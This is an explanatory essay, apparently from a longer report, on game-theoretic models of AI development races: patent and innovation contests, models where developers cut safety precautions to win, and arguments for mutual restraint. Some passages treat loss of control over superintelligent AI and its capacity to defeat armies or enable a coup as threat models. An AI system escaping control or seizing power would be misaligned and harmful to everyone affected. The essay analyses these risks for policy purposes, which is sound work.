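Firms in real markets rarely start out equal. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a company that dominates a market will outbid any newcomer for the next invention. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if a challenger gets the new patent, the two firms will share the market and earn 30 each. The patent is worth 30 to the challenger and 70 to the monopolist, whose earnings would otherwise fall from 100 to 30. The monopolist can therefore offer slightly more than 30 and keep its monopoly. The same is true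 whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together.

Vickers points out that if there are several ways into a monopolist's market, the monopolist must win every patent to keep a challenger out, while the challenger needs only one. If three patents would each let the challenger in, the monopolist must pay 90 to protect 70, so it does better to let the challenger enter. Gilbert and Newbery's argument also depends on patents staying with the firm that wins them. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that if firms can sell their patents, the firm that is better at research will win the race, and the incumbent can buy the patent.

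Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion from Gilbert and Newbery by making the date of discovery uncertain. Suppose an incumbent earns 5 a year from its current product, and a new product will be worth 100 to whichever firm invents it and will end the old product's profits. Both firms would gain 100 by winning rather than losing. But if the incumbent's research brings the discovery forward by a year, the incumbent loses 5 in profit. The challenger has no old product to lose, so it invests more and is more likely to win. Kenneth Arrow had similarly argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has.

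An incumbent's wish to keep its market can outweigh this when the improvement is small enough to leave the old product with some customers. The result also depends on who commits first. Etro found in *Innovation by Leaders* that where anyone can enter, an incumbent that can commit to its research spending in advance has more incentive to invest than any outsider.

AI companies may feel both pressures. A company that earns most of its money from search advertising gains less than a start-up does from a chatbot that replaces searches, but it has more to lose if only the start-up builds one. There are also many ways to build a good AI system, so even a dominant company would struggle to block them all.

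### When a lead ends the race

In Loury's model, a firm that has worked for years is no closer to success than one that has just started, so no firm can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues assumed instead that firms accumulate knowledge, and found that even a tiny lead can end a race almost as soon as it starts.

Suppose that research is worth its cost only once a firm has enough experience, and that the prize is large enough to support research by one firm but not by two. Two firms work at the same pace, but one started a month earlier. If both continue, the early starter will be the first to reach the point where it would never give up. Its rival would then expect to lose money by staying in, and would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival quits at once and saves its money, even though discovery depends partly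 on luck and its chance might have been almost as good.

The argument fails if the firm behind can overtake the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen when research comes in stages, because a lucky breakthrough can put the follower in front. It can also happen when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can then catch up before the leader can respond.

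Their model of delayed news shows how much depends on the size of the gap. The prize is 100. In each period, a firm can take one step for 10, take two steps for 30, or do nothing. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they tie, each has an even chance of winning. Neither sees the other's choice until the period is over.

If both firms are one step from the finish, each expects 40 if both take one step and 20 if both take two. If only one firm takes two steps, it gets 70 and its rival loses 10. Taking two steps is dominant, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader would prefer to take one step because it costs less, but then the follower could take two and tie. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 40 per cent of the time to guard against this, and the follower takes two steps 40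 per cent of the time and otherwise gives up. If the follower has three steps left, it cannot finish in time, so it gives up and the leader takes one step.

So the same firms, competing for the same prize, may race when they are level and slow down when one is clearly ahead. A larger prize makes them compete harder if they are close, but it makes no difference once the gap is two steps. If firms learn of each other's progress sooner, a smaller lead is enough to end the race.

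Christopher Harris and Vickers reached similar conclusions in 1985 and 1987. In their models, a firm's position depends partly on how far it is from the finish, but a firm that is more efficient, is more patient or values the prize more can be ahead even if it has further to go. If luck affects each stage, firms compete hardest when they are close together. In one version, where a firm wins by getting a certain distance ahead, both firms make much less effort once either has a lead, though neither stops entirely.

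Several AI developers are close together in the race, and each sees its rivals' released products more clearly than their unfinished ones. In the models, firms race hard under these conditions. The models also suggest that the race could slow if one company pulled far ahead, but only if its rivals gave up. They have less reason to give up when new products keep giving them another chance. Vickers also modelled a series of inventions and found that fierce competition for customers can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can let firms keep overtaking each other.

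### A contest for the gap between first and second place

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced a simpler model in 1980 to study how people compete for government favours. It leaves out time and stages. Each of two firms chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of their total spending.

Let W be the first prize and L the second. A firm that spends x while its rival spends y has an expected pay-off of L + (W − L)x/(x + y) − x. An extra unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it spends until (W − L)y/(x + y)² falls to 1. The firms are identical, so x = y and each spends (W − L)/4.

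| First prize | Second prize | Each firm spends | Each firm expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 10 | 970 |

If first place pays 100 and second place pays nothing, each firm spends 25, though each would have the same even chance of winning if both spent 1. If second place pays 60, each spends only 10, and they still spend 10 if both prizes rise by 900. Their spending depends on the difference between the prizes, which is the first-mover advantage. A forecast that AI will be worth trillions of dollars therefore doesn't show that companies will race hard for it, because that also requires first place to be worth much more than second.

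Adding rivals raises total spending, even though each firm spends less. If four firms compete for a single prize of 100, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75, compared with 50 when two firms compete.

### Evidence from disk drives, drugs and biology

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, examined which firms innovated in the disk drive industry. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts, and a firm's position remained a significant predictor after he controlled for technological opportunity, difficulty raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own use and in markets with many entrants. This difference supports the idea that firms were responding to particular rivals, although followers may also innovate more because catching up is easier than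 going first. Companies far behind the leaders also survived longer than one would expect in a winner-take-all race.

The drug industry looks less like a race. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used internal records from ten large pharmaceutical companies, broken down by research programme. If the companies had been racing, they should have responded to changes in each other's investment. After allowing for events that affected all of them, such as scientific advances, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between rivals' investments. They also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was going well. This suggests spillovers, meaning benefits that one developer's progress gives its rivals. A company can learn from its rivals' successes and failures which approaches work and which to avoid.

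In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured what scientists lose when another team beats them to a result. They used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the protein structures they have worked out. Scientists usually deposit a structure some time before the database makes it public, so Hill and Stein could find teams that had independently solved the same structure before either result was public. The teams that came second were about 18 per cent less likely to publish in a leading journal and received about 20 per cent fewer citations. They still received about 45 per cent of the two teams' combined citations, whereas under a winner-takes-all model they would have received none.

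In the spending contest, prizes of 55 and 45 would lead each team to spend 2.5, a tenth of what each would spend if the winner took all 100. But the biologists Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated how much a team loses by coming second, and people who overestimate that gap will race harder than the true pay-offs justify. The 55 per cent is also a share of citations, and a company with a patent or a loyal customer base might keep a far larger share of profits.

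### A contest for AGI in which losers also pay

Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri published a model in 2020 that treats AGI development as a spending contest. Two teams invest, and each bears the cost of its investment whether or not it wins. Unlike in the simpler contest, both can fail, because the problem may be too hard. Team i's chance of success is aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + x₁ + x₂), where xᵢ is its investment, aᵢ is the highest chance its technology allows and bᵢ reflects the difficulty of the research. Each team invests to maximise its chance of winning, but not so much that it expects to lose money.

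Suppose the prize is 100, investment costs 1 per unit and b is 10 for both teams. The stronger team has an a of 0.8 and the weaker team 0.6. The stronger team can break even if total investment is at most 70 (80 minus 10), and the weaker team if it is at most 50. The stronger team therefore invests 70, which gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the weaker team stays out. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of teams racing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large.

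This depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, it would invest only about 18 with no opponent, which gives the weaker team a chance to compete. In equilibrium, the stronger team invests 15 and has a 20 per cent chance of winning and an expected profit of 5. The weaker team invests 35 and has a 35 per cent chance of winning, but expects only to break even. A company that values winning for its own sake can therefore be more likely to win than a more capable one that maximises profit.

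Naudé and Dimitri also found that a second prize makes teams invest more, which seems to contradict the result of the simpler contest. In their model, a team can win the second prize by developing a useful AI system that falls short of AGI, and investing more improves its chances. In the simpler contest, the loser gets the second prize however little it spends. The effect of a second prize therefore depends on how a company wins it. If a company can wait and copy the winner, it has less reason to hurry. But if it must do most of the research itself before it can sell anything, income from lesser products gives it another reason to invest.

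The model's most specific prediction is that when two teams care only about winning, only one should compete unless they are exactly matched. This is too strong, since several companies are competing at the frontier. Profits from existing products, different motives or disagreement about who is strongest could explain why they all compete.

### Where AI strains the comparison

Most innovation models treat the prize as income. This assumption fits much of what AI companies do, but it does not fit a company whose leaders believe the winner will shape the future, or a government that fears a rival will dominate it.

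Spillovers fit AI more easily. Developers copy each other's published methods and learn from each other's products, as drug companies do, so a rival's breakthrough can help them as well as take their customers.

The models also assume that firms speed up by spending more money. AI developers can also speed up by testing a system less before they release it. A drug company has less scope to do this, because regulators won't let it sell a new drug until trials have shown that the drug is safe and effective. Customers benefit from competition between drug companies partly because of that rule.

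The most doubtful assumption for AI is that losers lose only what they spent. When both firms doubled their rates in the earlier example, customers gained about 18 and the firms lost 11, a net benefit of just under 7. If a disaster would cost 1,000, the extra speed would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of disaster by even 0.7 percentage points. The firms would consider only their own share of that loss.

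Economists have begun to add this danger to their models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each earn more as their own technology advances and less as their rival's does, but every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, each would rather stop if its rival also stops. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines a contest for a commercial prize with a danger that threatens every firm. A firm that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds.

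## The case that each side gains by racing even at the risk of disaster

The competition over AI resembles both an arms race and an innovation race, but it could also end in a disaster that eliminates every competitor's pay-off, whoever caused it.

| | Arms race | Innovation race | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the winner gets | Safety from its rival, or territory and concessions | Profit from a new product | Profit, power or both, unless there is a disaster |
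| What the runner-up gets | A loss, perhaps subjection | Nothing if the winner has a patent, more if it can copy | Anything from subjection to a good share of the market, unless there is a disaster |
| What a rival's progress does | Hurts | Hurts by taking customers, helps through spillovers | The same as in an innovation race, but also adds to a danger that everyone shares |
| Whether there is a finish | No | Yes, though another race may follow | Yes in most models, where it is the arrival of AGI |
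| Who suffers an accident | Mostly the country that owns the weapon | The firm and its customers | Everyone, including developers who took care |
| What goes wrong in equilibrium | Both sides pay for weapons that cancel each other out | Firms spend too much, though customers may gain | Developers take fewer precautions than they would all prefer |

One might expect a shared danger to make everyone careful, but in several models it doesn't.

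### Cutting precautions to come first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

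Every team gets 0 after a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams, and it corresponds to the first-mover advantage described above. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected pay-off of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60 per cent. Winning now carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but the team's expected pay-off still rises to 0.54, while its rival's falls to about 0.4. The rival has the same reason to cut its own precautions. Both teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the added risk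 of disaster from a further cut would cancel out the better chance of winning. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races end in disaster and each team's expected pay-off is only 0.25.

If there are n teams and one lowers its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the team's expected gain is esd/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut lowers its pay-off by d, so its expected loss is d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

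With four teams instead of two, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. With two teams, halving the enmity between them restores complete safety. Doubling μ does too, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. If capability hardly matters, no team takes any precautions.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

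### Racing for something that nobody should want

Somebody always builds AI in this model, so it cannot show whether the teams would prefer that nobody did. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms may race to build AGI even when they would prefer that nobody built it. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

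They also found a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda works, she explained that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that built it and nothing to its rivals. Building it carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost every firm 300. The firm that builds it expects to gain 70 from success and lose 90 from disaster, a net loss of 20. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it expects to lose 90, so it does better to race.

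This might explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the danger while spending billions on development. It also gives a selfish firm a reason to want regulation, since a rule that slowed everyone would spare it the choice between −20 and −90. But a company might also want regulation to keep out newcomers, so a chief executive's call for rules does not show which game the companies are in.

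### The "suicide region"

In the example, a firm's expected pay-off is 70 higher if it wins than if it loses. If a disaster cost each firm 3,000 instead of 300, those pay-offs would be −830 and −900, still a difference of 70. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) calls this the cancellation effect and concludes from it that the size of the disaster does not deter anyone.

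His model has two players who can deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, q the chance that it is safe, S the share of its value that goes to the player who comes second, D the loss that a disaster would cause each player, and I the cost of deployment. The pay-offs are:

- leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss (1 − q)D is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better if V is greater than I/(q(1 − 2S)). But the leader expects a net gain only if V is greater than (I + (1 − q)D)/(q(1 − S)), which does depend on the expected loss. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss.

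If q is 0.7, S is 0, D is 300 and I is 10, the region runs from 14 to 143. Increasing D tenfold raises the upper end to 1,300 but leaves the lower end at 14. A greater danger therefore widens the range of cases in which the players deploy at an expected loss. Tan infers that a limited accident, which many people hope would serve as a warning, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the pay-offs.

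He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. In his AI race, a player that waits suffers the disaster anyway. Ordinary research races also differ, because a firm loses at most what it invested, and uncertainty gives it a reason to wait and see.

The danger can even encourage racing if each player thinks it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a developer believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.7 and its rival's with probability 0.6. Coming first is then worth an extra 0.1 × D to it, which is 30 if D is 300 and 300 if D is 3,000, so the more it fears a disaster, the more it will hurry. Tan calls this extra value the saviour premium, and sees the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and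 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

Tan's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption about the rival. He compares leading with following, which is possible only if somebody has deployed. If neither player deploys, each gets 0. When V is 100 and the other figures are as above, deploying alone yields −30 and waiting while the rival deploys yields −90. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, for an expected pay-off of −60. Each player therefore does best to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races, which makes this a stag hunt.

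In a stag hunt, a larger disaster can make waiting the better choice even when the rival is less likely to wait. When D, the size of the disaster, is 300, a player does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait too. When D is 3,000, a 4 per cent chance that the rival will wait is enough.

Tan replies that his model begins with the race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as the default. Abraham and colleagues' model gives the same answer in that situation, because the loss from disaster cancels out there too once the rival races. Tan has therefore shown only that danger does not deter a player who is sure the rival will race.

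Tan also proposes a remedy that works without trust. Developers would have to deposit money before deploying AGI, and would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. This penalty falls on the leader alone, so it does not cancel. It would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster to make the leader as cautious as the two players together would want. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit that much against the ruin of the world, but a smaller deposit would still raise the value at which players deploy.

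### Gan's estimate of how much competition speeds things up

In Tan's model, a player that holds back does nothing to reduce the danger. In Gan's model, holding back reduces the danger a little, because each company's systems add their own share. Gan can therefore calculate how much faster companies go when they compete than they would under a speed limit that binds them all.

Gan studies what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that slows down has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Halving the share used to make AI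 more capable, from 50 to 25 per cent, therefore delays the end of the period by only about four months.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs if none has happened yet. It rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A month's delay adds a month of exposure to existing systems, but it also gives researchers another month to learn how to make later ones safe. In Gan's main calculation, the extra learning reduces the risk by more than the extra exposure adds to it.

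Suppose hazard would fall by a certain amount if every company in the industry took a month longer. If only one of N companies delays, hazard falls by 1/N of that amount. The company loses r, the monthly rate at which it discounts later income, and a further k(N − 1)p/N because its odds of winning the commercial prize worsen. Here k measures how strongly early arrival improves the odds, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying the gain and the losses by N shows that the company gains from another month of delay only if the industry-wide reduction in hazard exceeds Nr + k(N − 1)p.

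A common rule delays everyone together, so nobody's odds of winning change and the companies take the full hazard into account. Delay is then worthwhile if the reduction in hazard exceeds only r.

Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, k at 0.075 and p at one half. With these values, a company with a one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, and the winner receives four times as much as each loser. The hurdle that waiting must clear is 8.3 per cent a month for a racing company, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. This is about 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, which is 0.25 per cent a month.

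The table gives the results, along with two imaginary cases in which Gan removes one cause of haste and leaves the other.

| What the companies consider | Hurdle, per cent a month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize, and a third of the hazard | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard from their own research | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
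| No reward for speed, and a third of the hazard | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the drop. If he first makes each company count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39 per cent of the drop. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

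Companies race because they ignore part of the hazard they create and because speed improves their odds of winning the prize. These two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard will accept three times as much danger for any private gain from speed, including better odds of winning. Either cause alone would produce a much slower race.

The common rule's pace looks extreme because companies would spend almost nothing on improving their systems for nearly six years. Greater impatience changes this less than one might expect. Gan's discount rate is 3 per cent a year, but if the companies discounted at 9 per cent, their hurdle under a common rule would be 0.75 per cent a month and, according to the table, they would still take 55 months.

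But the rule maximises only the companies' joint pay-off, leaving out what the public would lose by waiting for better AI and what people outside the industry would lose in a disaster. If the companies may delay by no more than a year, the best common rule takes 30 months and still carries a 47 per cent chance of disaster.

### More companies, and open publication

In Gan's model, each additional company makes the others hurry. With two companies, they use 11 per cent of their computing power for research, and the chance of disaster is 53 per cent. With four, they use 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 per cent. In Loury's model of an ordinary innovation race, by contrast, extra rivals make each firm invest less.

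Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more competitors mean more danger, and so does Gan, but they model different changes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, as if a large company broke up, while Gan adds companies that bring their own computing power. In his main calculation, Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case he calculated, from one company to five.

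Gan's most surprising result is that companies would choose the same slow pace under open publication as under a common rule. If every company immediately published its findings about AI capabilities, all of them would always work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would still bring the danger forward for everyone, but it would bring the company's own arrival forward by only a third as much as before. The reward for haste would therefore shrink in the same proportion as the hazard the company counts.

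This holds only if publication is complete and immediate. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan does not consider that foreign rivals could also read the findings. The hazard in his model is loss of control over AI, so it excludes the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with the published research.

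### How far to trust the figures

Gan describes his numbers as a scenario rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75 per cent chance of disaster and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then chose the value of k that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for companies to race this fast, but does not predict that they will.

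The size of the danger affects both the outcome and the main reason companies hurry. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the hurdle for a racing company falls to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of disaster to about 4 per cent. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 per cent if he removes it second, an average of 44 per cent. The larger cause is now that companies ignore the danger they impose on each other.

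If the chance of disaster is below about 12 per cent, the companies would devote more than half their computing power to research even if they were not competing. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though he argues that the risk from a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. If the danger is small, then, his figures do not support blaming competition for most of the haste.

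### What changes if second place pays well

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes completely safe if the first-mover advantage is small enough. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study an agreement in which every developer promises to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Developers then have less reason to fear losing, because some of the winner's profit would still do good.

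The two teams in the earlier example chose a safety level of 0.5 and could expect 0.25 each. Suppose both think that a dollar given to good causes is worth 60 per cent as much as a dollar of their own. If each promises to give away 62.5 per cent of the prize, the winner of a safe race gets 0.75 and the loser 0.375. That is enough to make both choose complete safety, and each then expects about 0.56, more than double what it expected before. Bova and colleagues found that firms have most to gain from such an agreement when the competition is most dangerous. But the agreement works only if each firm believes that the winner will keep its promise, and by then the winner may be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

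The other models require more sharing, or sharing has less effect in them. In the example of Tan's model with a disaster cost of 300, the suicide region disappears only when the player in second place gets about 47 per cent of the value of AGI. His result therefore holds even without extreme inequality between first and second place, as long as the difference in value between them exceeds the cost of deployment.

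In Gan's model, if the winner receives only twice as much as each loser and nothing else changes, racing companies cut their research share from 50 to about 8 per cent, but the chance of disaster is still 49 per cent. Even with no reward for speed, the chance of disaster is twice what it would be under a common rule. A large first-mover advantage makes the race much more dangerous, but even without one, companies would go faster than they would jointly choose.

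The runner-up can also do well, because it learns from the leader's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may then wait too long, each hoping that another will try the technology first, while a strong first-mover advantage makes them deploy too soon. Waiting for another firm to have an accident makes sense only for a firm that expects to survive it, so this reason for caution applies to faulty products but not to a disaster that ends everyone's pay-off.

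### What changes if developers can respond or buy more safety

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, and the companies in Gan's model commit to a fixed research share for the whole period, so none of them can speed up in response to a rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and change their speed at any time. A firm that abandons a slow pace may then gain little, because its rival will start racing too.

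Racing is the only stable outcome in their model when the danger is low. When the danger is moderate, the firms may either race or keep to a safe pace, and when it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer stable. This contradicts Tan's claim that the size of the danger does not affect the decision to race. It does not refute Armstrong and colleagues' account of a race in which developers commit early or cannot see what their rivals are doing.

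The results of Gan's model also depend heavily on the assumption that each company's safety share is fixed at 5 per cent. His companies use 45 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, but the income from those customers does not count in their pay-offs. As Gan acknowledges, a company that could choose its safety share freely would move that computing power into safety research. The 75 per cent chance of disaster thus depends partly on ruling out a precaution that would not lower the companies' pay-offs. Real companies care about income from customers, so they would lose something by taking this precaution, but they can still raise their safety share above 5 per cent.

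In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when the number of firms is below a critical level, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed, but they make it more dangerous when the number is above that level. If only a few firms were competing, a government that restricted computing power to slow the race could therefore delay AGI but increase the risk from each firm's AGI.

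## The case that shared danger makes restraint the better choice

A country gains nothing by building superintelligence first if it then loses control of it. If rushing makes losing control likely enough, a government that understands the danger should want to hold back, provided its rival does too. On this view, countries and companies race mainly because each expects the others to, and they would stop if they could trust one another to stop as well.

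Tan's argument that the size of a disaster deters nobody applies only if somebody is sure to finish the race. People who favour restraint think governments should compare racing with a world in which nobody races. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the popular argument that "we" must build AGI because otherwise "they" will. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), call the competition between countries a stag hunt. In their version, the stag is partly avoiding mistakes, such as reckless use of AI in a conflict or a spiral of escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

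### Turning the case for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race is too dangerous to be desirable.

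One danger is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent for good would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not know what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, which they think very unlikely at the scale required. Or China might expect to win, but only a very close race would give it that confidence, and a close race leaves no time for precautions. Better security does not solve the problem, because preventing China from keeping up by stealing the research gives it more reason to attack.

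Another danger is loss of control. A country's AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to defeat every other army and AI system, because rivals could match slower progress. Such fast improvement would leave researchers little time to work out how to control the AI, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one.

Even if the government kept control, the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a coup would become much easier. Winning could therefore end the liberal democracy that Americans hoped to protect by racing.

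A country has to get past all three dangers to win. If it had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each (an invented figure), it would have a 51 per cent chance of getting past them all.

The argument is strong against someone who expects superintelligence to bring total victory. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages, because that person can doubt both decisive victory and the worst dangers and still want to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the dominant view in American politics in 2024 was of this second kind, but they add that a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

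*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also lists war and loss of control among the dangers. The third is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The paper gives a further reason to fear war. Analysts can count aircraft and missiles, but they measure AI badly, so two countries could go to war, each believing it would win.

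Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, distinguishes the danger of competing for AGI from the danger of AGI itself. In what he calls the steering wheel problem, passengers who fight over the wheel can crash the car before it arrives anywhere. Competition over AGI could likewise end in catastrophe long before AGI exists, for example through a war over data centres, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being hard to control. But if only a struggle over the wheel causes a crash, the game is chicken, and each passenger wants the other to let go. Restraint by both is the natural answer only if grabbing the wheel is dangerous even when nobody resists.

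### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the competition to develop AI is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two figures by mistake.) Compared with racing, a country that holds back gains 8 if its rival does the same and loses 1 if the rival races, so it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is greater than one in nine. With pay-offs like these, a treaty would hold even if inspectors missed a great deal. Katzke and Futerman also see little need to punish cheats, since nobody who trusted the others even a little would want to cheat.

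Katzke and Futerman give another example, in which racing is the better choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. Racing carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for restraint, so the United States races. Katzke and Futerman use the case to show that a government can rationally gamble with human survival. Restraint can also require far more trust than one chance in nine, since here the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence. In general, a government that cares only about survival will hold back if its rival is less likely to build superintelligence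 than its own project is to end in disaster. Inspections of the rival therefore have to be more reliable when the danger from the government's own project is smaller.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) call mutual restraint on frontier AI the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only its own restraint, which in a stag hunt is rational only if it is confident enough that the other side will hold back too.

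All this assumes that a government values a safe victory no more than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and many governments may value victory more. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a government, and disaster and subjection are both worth 0. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, racing against a cautious rival has an expected value of 90. The government will hold back only if it values the present balance of power at more than 90. Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", may value it at much less. Tan argues that fear can also weaken restraint, because a government that regards second place as infinitely bad will strip away safeguards to move faster.

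One reply, made in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that racing makes the other side more likely to race. The 90 in the example is the pay-off against a rival that stays cautious. If American racing would cause China to race as well, the United States should expect less than 90, and it may do better to hold back even though it would like to dominate.

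### When it pays to pause even if the rival races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues at KU Leuven and elsewhere, assumes that governments may want dominance and examines how bad a disaster must be to stop them from racing. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means taking every precaution, but a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. A winner that paused has a safe system, while one that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster that strikes both states. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

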